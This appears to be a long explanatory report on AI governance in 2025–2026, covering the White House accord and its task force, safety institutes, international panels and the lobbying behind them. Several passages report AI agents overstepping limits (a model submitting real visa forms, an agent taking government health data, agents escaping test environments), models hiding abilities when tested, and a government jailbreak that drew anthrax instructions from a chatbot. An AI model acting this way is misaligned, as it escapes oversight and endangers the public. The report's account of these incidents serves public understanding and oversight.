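| House task force | 24 members of Congress, half from each party | Recommend policy to Congress | End of 2024 | 89 recommendations | Finished in December 2024 |
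| Homeland Security board | 22 executives, officials, academics and campaigners | Advise on AI in critical infrastructure | None announced | A voluntary framework | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | More than 100 expert contributors, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | Sum up the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI | Roughly yearly | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Active in 2026 |
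| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly | Sum up the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Yearly | Preliminary report in July 2026 | Active in 2026 |

### What did the companies promise in the White House accord?

The Super Intelligence Force inherited its main job from the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and six companies had signed a few days earlier, on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let the American testing body examine its models.

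The companies promised to set up internal controls to keep their models behaving as intended, and to fix problems promptly. Each would also hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work and that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). A committee of each company's board would then read the internal and external auditors' findings. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to.

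Trump called the accord "morally binding", but TechSpot found no mention of any penalty for breaking it. The companies also appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Keeping them private would weaken even the moral pressure to comply, because the public would not know which companies had failed their audits.

The word "audit" therefore overstates what the accord provides. The law requires listed American companies to be audited, a public body inspects the auditors' work, and investors can read the auditors' opinions. An AI company that signed the accord hires its auditor voluntarily and, as far as anyone can tell, decides how much the auditor sees. The accord is much like the voluntary commitments companies had made before, except that it adds an auditor.

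Administration officials think the arrangement is stronger than it looks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, and that these rival traditional government oversight. Suppose an auditor tells the board of a listed company in March that its AI agents can evade their monitors. In April the chief executive assures investors that the agents are under control. In May an agent causes an expensive accident and the share price falls. Shareholders could sue, and their lawyers would seek the March report as evidence. A director who foresees this has a strong reason to get the monitors fixed in March.

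I would expect directors to take that threat seriously.

But securities law protects investors, and most people a dangerous model could hurt own no shares in the company that built it. A company whose model harmed strangers without lowering its share price would have little to fear from shareholders. Listed companies also have a much heavier duty to keep investors informed, and Anthropic filed for a public share offering only in October.

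The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could provide another route to a penalty. It can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could try the same approach with a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is well placed to notice a broken promise, but he would still have to be willing to bring the case.

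Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories were open to legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

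### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force?

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he announced the Force. It seems to have taken the committee's place, since it has about as many members and has put two officials in charge of carrying out the accord. There was no sign of a separate oversight board by early December.

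Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. During Trump's first term Clayton, a lawyer, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. That background may help explain the faith in auditors. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence secretary, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press.

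These people disagree with one another. According to Curi, Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Clayton's job is to get them to agree on a common policy, which a task force can do but a testing body cannot, because nobody at the testing body outranks a cabinet secretary.

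The Force's charter reportedly calls for plans against AI-enabled threats but also warns against overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. Clayton similarly said the Force would assess the risks while preventing rules that stifle innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The warning about capture could support arguments for either looser or stricter rules. Large companies may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but they may also persuade officials to adopt rules too weak to change anything.

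Kupor argued to Curi for holding back on regulation. He said the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that then had unintended consequences. He has a point about fixed technical limits, which could be out of date within months. His argument is weaker against a duty to report accidents, because such reports are one of the main ways officials keep their knowledge current.

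### What had the Force done by December?

The Force's first action concerned visa applications. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

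Clayton and his vice chairs responded by telling AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. In a message quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, they warned that they would not tolerate late reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so its leaders could only pressure a company through the agencies they run or through the president.

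The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120 days, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how the members divided the work:

- **Reporting and response.** Michael's committee would design a way for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
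- **Critical infrastructure.** Kupor would lead this committee. He had told Curi that he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.
- **Law enforcement and responsibility.** Ferguson would lead this one. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.
- **The accord.** Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, would run a working group on putting it into practice.

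The members also commissioned a report on risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members mostly come from outside government. Gold reports that it will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is the closest the Force has come to addressing loss of control. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead the study. Trump had already appointed Huang and Zuckerberg to the council in March 2026, so two of the people who signed the accord may help assess the risks of their own companies' products. This should be a concern, since the charter warns against regulatory capture.

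The Force may since have softened its approach to incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes it as urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The news page of a software company is weak evidence, but the policy would make sense. After Anthropic came forward about the visa forms, a public warning to the whole industry followed. A company that expects blame for every report has a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents. American aviation officials addressed this problem in the 1970s by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly reported their own unintentional mistakes.

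The most concrete result came in December, when the six signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outsiders can check whether these deadlines are met, which is an improvement on a general promise. But the auditors are due before the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have to wait until January to learn what counts as a pass.

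By early December the Force had not issued its final report, and it had not discussed any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Kupor thought one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, mentions another idea, which is to let the industry form a self-regulatory organisation that sets safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, which can fine or expel its members. But its power comes from a law that requires most brokers to join and from a government regulator that supervises it. Without such a law, an AI version would lose its power over any company that chose to leave.

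The Force's advantage over an ordinary advisory committee is that its leaders run agencies and can carry out some of their own recommendations. But it is due to finish in February, only weeks after the first board reviews, while the accord it monitors has no end date. Unless Trump extends the Force or gives its job to a permanent office, nobody in government will have the specific task of asking what the auditors found.

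### What became of two earlier American bodies?

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives created a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. That December the task force published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, on subjects from farming to copyright. None of the chapters was about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The task force advised Congress to legislate in small steps and to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

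Congress has largely followed the easiest part of this advice, and has passed no general law on AI. The best example of a recommendation that became law is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The task force wanted victims of harmful AI-generated content to have the tools they need, and the act requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. But senators had introduced the bill six months before the task force reported, so it would probably have passed anyway. The task force also set out arguments for and against letting federal law override state AI laws, and recommended further study. In December 2025, before Congress had settled the matter, Trump issued an order against differing state laws.

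The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had more famous members and did not last as long. President Biden called for it in his 2023 order on AI, and Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, named 22 members in April 2024. They included Amodei, Huang, Pichai and Sam Altman of OpenAI, along with an airline executive, the governor of Maryland and several civil rights advocates. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Zuckerberg nor Musk had a seat.

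The board helped the department write a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, for AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The framework assigned responsibilities to cloud computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed a heightened risk to infrastructure. Two months later Trump returned to office, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board.

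Some of the board's advice matches what companies now do. Five leading developers have agreed to government testing, and the 2026 accord calls for independent auditors. It is hard to credit the board with either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first testing agreements three months before the framework appeared, and the accord came from an administration that had shown no interest in keeping the board. However, three of the six people who signed the accord had served on the board, so they had already heard the idea of independent auditors.

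### How do scientific panels differ?

Scientific panels do not recommend policies, so they have less reason to bargain over their conclusions. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the series planned at Bletchley with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and the advisory panel that governments nominate can only comment on drafts. By contrast, government delegates approve the summaries of the best-known scientific reports on climate change line by line. The drawback of the AI report's process is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

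When experts disagree, the panel describes the disagreement in its report rather than voting on an answer. On loss of control, for example, it set out both sides, judged that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk, and found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A minister will not get a simple instruction from the report, but will learn which parts of the question are open.

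A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues tried to address this with two short updates in autumn 2025, between the full editions. Even so, in the months after the February 2026 edition, several companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments. People regained control, so the incidents did not refute the judgement, but anyone relying on the February edition in October would have missed some of the most relevant evidence.

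The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a more political appointment process. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes 40 experts from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio is among them, so the two panels are not entirely separate sources of advice.

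The Assembly asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so its members do not have to agree on what governments should do. They still have to agree on how to describe the evidence, which may be harder for 40 people from many disciplines and political systems than for a chair with a chosen team of writers. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so if an army lost control of an AI system that selected targets, the panel could not write a report on that system, even if it were relevant to the wider risk.

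The panel issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members and in time for a meeting of governments on AI in Geneva that month. The panel's audience includes many countries that have no testing body and were not at Bletchley. Its weakness is that the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based, voted against the appointment of its members and has no obligation to act on its findings. But no single government can dismiss the panel the way the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its board.

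## How did other countries follow, and how do they work together?

Several governments wanted their own AI experts in addition to the yearly reports of international panels. According to The Star, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed institutes similar to Britain's by May 2026. South Korea also had one.

The table covers the seven of these countries outside Europe. "By" means the institute existed at that time and may be older. The network in the third column is a group of governments that compare how they test AI. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities, including work on loss of control, that scientists from 13 countries drew up in 2026.

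| Country | Institute founded | In the network? | Work that bears on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Yes | A staff member contributed to the Singapore Consensus |
| Singapore | By late 2024 | Yes | The government organised the Singapore Consensus |
| Canada | By late 2024 | Yes | Advice on which findings about weapons and hacking to withhold |
| South Korea | By May 2026 | Yes | Two staff members contributed to the Singapore Consensus |
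| Australia | Announced 25 November 2025 | Yes | Research on frontier models and autonomous agents |
| India | By May 2026 | No | An official of the IT ministry contributed to the Singapore Consensus |
| China | By May 2026 | No | Two researchers from a state academy contributed to the Singapore Consensus |

Japan launched its institute just over three months after the Bletchley summit. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies, including the national police and the health and farm ministries, take part along with five related organisations, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). This structure suits coordination better than laboratory work, which fits the institute's early decision to rely on its partners' tests.

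Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It has its own technical specialists and works with the country's electronic intelligence agency. Its three stated goals are to test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to harms, and to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. The institute's description of its work mentions frontier models and agents that pursue goals autonomously, but not extinction or loss of control.

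An accident then led the Australian government to go further than the British model. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without permission from a government health statistics website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies. Companies would have to report incidents quickly, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Australian law may therefore soon require companies to report early signs of loss of control, although the government has not yet decided the penalties.

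### Why did governments copy the model?

Summit diplomacy is the best documented reason for founding an institute, at least in Japan's case. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) presents the institute as a response to growing international interest in AI safety. MLex's *Japan launches its own AI safety institute* (2024) adds that it was to develop evaluation standards in step with the American and British institutes. Three months after the launch, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union backed a network of such institutes. This gave other governments a reason to have one, although having one was not a condition of joining. Australia was a founding member in November 2024, a year before it announced an institute.

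British advice probably helped in Australia's case. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told reporters that the British institute had become a template for others. It is an inference, however, that the visit changed any minister's mind. Australian ministers had plenty of other examples to follow, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, named the EU, the United States, Japan and Canada alongside Britain.

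Australia also departed from the British model, putting "safety" in its institute's name nine months after the British had taken the word out of theirs. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025), the two responsible ministers, promised that the institute would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, including standards of fairness. UK AISI has no such role, and British ministers had just told it not to work on bias.

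Influence over international governance is one of the Australian institute's stated goals. It is a plausible guess that most other countries want such influence too. A small country with no frontier developer has little to bargain with, and a team that can run good tests at least gives it something to offer.

Companies may also have encouraged the spread of institutes, because one technical office is easier to deal with than several ministries. This too is mostly inference. The American body describes itself as the industry's main point of contact, and Australia's institute has signed memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, but neither fact shows that companies asked for a single contact.

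### What does the international network do?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the American commerce and state departments. Its members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Members have run several joint tests. According to Australia's institute, these aimed to improve how countries test foundation models, to check how AI works in different languages, and to assess risks from agents, such as data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Testing across languages suits a network because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili, and few institutes have staff who can check all three.

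In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, so their preferences probably played a part.

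The British and American governments describe the network's purpose differently. Narayan, the British minister, spoke of trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American body takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with such different aims can still agree on how to run a test, and so far the network has mostly limited itself to agreeing on test methods.

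In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, that seem unlikely to draw objections. The members agreed that testers should decide what they are testing for before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the results for errors, and explain the main findings in language a policymaker can follow.

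They left five questions open. One is whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Suppose a model scores 90% on a chemistry exam. A minister cannot tell whether that score is alarming without a theory of what stops an amateur from making a nerve agent. The score might be alarming if the main obstacle is knowledge, but it means much less if the main obstacle is getting the ingredients.

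In July the members met again, in Seoul, and completed their first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testers who use existing sets of questions and have software, often another AI model, mark the answers. Much of the advice is about the surprisingly hard task of making results comparable.

Suppose one institute asks a model 100 questions and it gets 60 right, while another institute asks it 100 different questions of the same difficulty and it gets 66 right. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so the two results are consistent. If each institute had asked 2,500 questions and found the same percentages, chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The institutes would have to look for another cause, such as the wording of the questions or the strictness of the marking.

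Under the guidance, marking should always be the same, because otherwise testers are comparing markers instead of models. The wording of prompts may vary if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a tester who does it badly may declare a dangerous model harmless.

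The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for extreme risk. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a novice, or tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also does not explain how to interpret results. Nearly two years after the San Francisco meeting, the network's detailed common guidance covered only the easiest kind of test. The members had a sensible reason to start with automated tests, since new testers usually do, and they plan to turn to agents next.

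Individual members have gone a little further. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three papers that take up questions from February. The Singaporean paper is about testing a whole AI system, with its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone, and the Canadian paper is about secrecy. The French institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a result could change, and to start with cheap tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

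### Where does cooperation stop?

UK AISI's staff attack AI models to test their safeguards. In May 2026, four staff members asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it supplied a list of equipment and a recipe. The reporters who described the test agreed not to name the chatbot.

The secrecy protects the public from people who would repeat the trick, but it also keeps the result from people who could use it well. For example, an official in Kenya choosing a chatbot for hospitals would want to know which one the trick worked on. Because UK AISI is so selective about sharing its research, even members of the network may not hear about such a finding.

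The Canadian institute proposes "selective disclosure" as a compromise. Testers would publish the purpose and method of a test and withhold the dangerous details, such as questions about weapons or the prompts that defeated a safeguard. Another reason to withhold questions is that a developer may train its next model on them, deliberately or not, and the model will then score well without being any more capable. Selective disclosure should let readers judge whether a test was any good, but another institute would still need the questions to repeat it.

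Joining the network does not give members access to models. Of the members outside the United States, only Britain was able to test Anthropic's Mythos. The network's ten members can share methods widely, but only two of them have the most important evidence.

The network has survived diplomatic disagreements between its members. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, although France was their partner in the network. Neither left the network, and Britain was coordinating it by the end of the year. A shared method of marking test answers commits a government to much less than a declaration about how the world should govern AI, so it is easier for a government to keep working on the method while refusing to sign the declaration.

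China's absence from the network is more serious, because China is the main rival to the United States in developing frontier models. It is also building its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. That month, a Chinese state academy also invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), who include Elham Tabassi, formerly the American institute's chief technology officer, report both developments in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

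The new organisation has no Western signatories and few African ones. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. The experts disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. But they noted that Chinese AI law uses categories of risk from the international safety reports, so some Western-led work on AI risk has reached Chinese legislators without any shared institution.

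The two governments have also begun to deal with each other directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The channel would be useful even if the two sides never exchanged test results. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack.

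### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to work together than their governments have. The Singaporean government brought many of them to a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, the second of its kind, and published the result in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has more than 100 contributors. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, along with employees of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

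Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries competing to make AI more capable can still cooperate on safety, because research on AI's risks helps everyone and sharing it usually does the sharer little harm. Many of the risks also cross borders, so each side gains if the other's models are safe. The argument is weakest where the same research can be used to improve both safety and capability. For instance, a developer can use a hard test of hacking ability to measure how dangerous its model is, but also as a target for training a better hacker.

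The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The new edition adds a fourth area, the resilience of society, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Models that anyone can download are a large part of the problem. Users can remove their safeguards, and Casper and Mindermann put them only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If a closed model becomes able to find flaws in banking software in January, defenders may have only until spring to fix them before anyone can download a similar model.

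Loss of control is also among the priorities. Models that recognise a test may hide what they can do, or behave as though they shared their developer's aims. The contributors want tests that work even then. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. For example, one model might write code, a second review it and a third check the reviews. If all three miss the same error, the report that reaches the engineer won't mention it. The contributors therefore ask for ways to verify the supervision.

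A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. It compares rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and finds that some principles are much easier to put into practice than others. Methods for systems of many interacting agents are still at the research stage.

It is much easier to agree on what to study than on what to forbid. Casper and Mindermann call the consensus "not a policy document", and the contributors speak only for themselves. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The listed contributors include staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the American testing body.

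## Who pressed governments to act?

The Singapore Consensus called mainly for research, but other advocates asked ministers and presidents for money, laws and even a halt to AI training. By the end of 2023, some of these advocates were working in government.

| Group | Examples | How they gained access | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Open Philanthropy | Paid for think tanks, training and fellowships | More people working on catastrophic risk |
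| Think tanks | RAND | Gave evidence, sent drafts and lent staff | Safety reports from developers; controls on chip exports |
| Researchers | Paul Christiano, David Krueger | Took government posts | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Campaign groups | Future of Life Institute | Published open letters and lobbied | A pause in training; binding rules |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Met heads of government and offered early access to models | Well-funded government testers |

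Researchers can fairly easily establish who paid whom, who met whom and who sent a draft. Influence is much harder to establish, because that requires knowing what a government would have done otherwise. Campaigners may also exaggerate their influence so that donors think their money made a difference, and opponents may exaggerate it to portray a policy as the work of a clique.

### The British advisers

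In September 2023 Politico's European edition reported that "Silicon Valley doomers" linked to effective altruism were shaping Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated the members of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It published its findings, which concerned four people, in a report and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

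| Adviser | Role | Reported interests |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; Sunak's joint representative for the summit | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that two founders of DeepMind had backed in 2017 and 2022 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Google had given his research institute, Mila, $10 million since 2016 |
| David Krueger | One of two expert researchers | About $2.3 million in grants from funders linked to effective altruism |
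| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; his research centre was a partner of the taskforce |

Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. "Personally" is probably misleading, because grants of that size usually pay for a laboratory's students and computers. More than half of the money came from Open Philanthropy, according to the list in The Citizens' report.

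Christiano's connections were closer. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship on its page about the grant. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's research centre. The journalists asked the technology department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not answer.

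In its other answers, the government said that Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chairman, and the department were responsible for identifying and addressing any conflict with his duties. It also said that all appointments would comply with the department's normal conflicts policy and the usual rules on jobs after leaving. The department did not explain what this meant in practice. Requiring advisers to declare their interests does not make those declarations public, and a published register would have answered the question about Christiano.

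The jobs, grants and investments are on record. The Citizens went further and attributed the summit's focus on distant catastrophe to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". That explanation has a few problems.

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, but the government did not name Bengio, Christiano and Krueger to the taskforce until September, so their appointments cannot explain his decision to hold it. They may have advised ministers informally before they were appointed. The timing does not rule out Clifford's influence, because he was already advising on the taskforce that spring.

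The journalists also left out advisers who did not fit their account, such as the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, who both sat on the advisory board. Security officials have their own reasons to worry about AI.

Money from technology companies and belief in effective altruism often push people toward opposite positions. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Google's gifts to Mila evidently did not keep him from signing, even though Google would have had to stop too.

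### Who paid the fellows in Washington?

Politico published a larger investigation in the United States in October 2023. Its main finding, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), was that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in government.

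The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, trained fellows and helped them find placements. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and their placements lasted a year or two.

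Open Philanthropy had published a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort of its technology policy fellowship, so Lazzaro went too far in describing the operation as covert. Still, a voter or lobbyist who met a Senate aide would have had little reason to look up who paid the aide's salary.

Politico cited critics of the arrangement who feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on any policy in which their funder had an interest.

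Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work "entirely driven by their host organization". Some evidence supports this. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Blumenthal had also just proposed licences for advanced AI, which would have restricted the companies far more than most of the rules that critics said the fellows would displace.

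But a funder can shape policy without giving anyone instructions. Suppose the only person in a senator's office who understands AI came through a fellowship programme whose main donor worries about catastrophe. The office will probably hear about catastrophe even if the fellow never speaks to the donor. Horizon's experts were also more valuable because Congress had so few of its own.

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, hosted a Horizon fellow in his office. While the fellow was there, the office sent letters raising concerns about sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and in August 2025 Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. Many effective altruists support such controls, but so do many China hawks, and Banks would plausibly have introduced the bill without the fellow. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate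 put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law.

Horizon has since grown, and by the end of 2025 it had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Its donors have become harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024, well over half of it through funds that let wealthy people give without being named in the recipient's accounts.

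Before effective altruists used this route into government, Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) noted this a year and a half before Politico wrote about the fellows. The arrangement raised the same questions because Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

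### RAND and President Biden's order

The best evidence of influence concerns RAND, a large American research organisation that has advised the armed forces since the 1940s. Its president, Jason Matheny, told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action that the White House would announce the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI days later.

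In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND employees had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, especially for section 4. That section required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on the models' training and safety test results. A RAND spokesman said it had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results.

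Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, demanded an explanation in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. Together with the drafts and Matheny's remarks, this overlap makes a strong case that RAND helped write the order, though the overlap alone would prove little because many experts were recommending safety tests that autumn. Nobody has shown that the White House would have left out reporting rules without RAND's help.

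Cruz also pointed to the $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, and to Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Matheny had given up that seat in December 2023, though he held it when Biden signed the order. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

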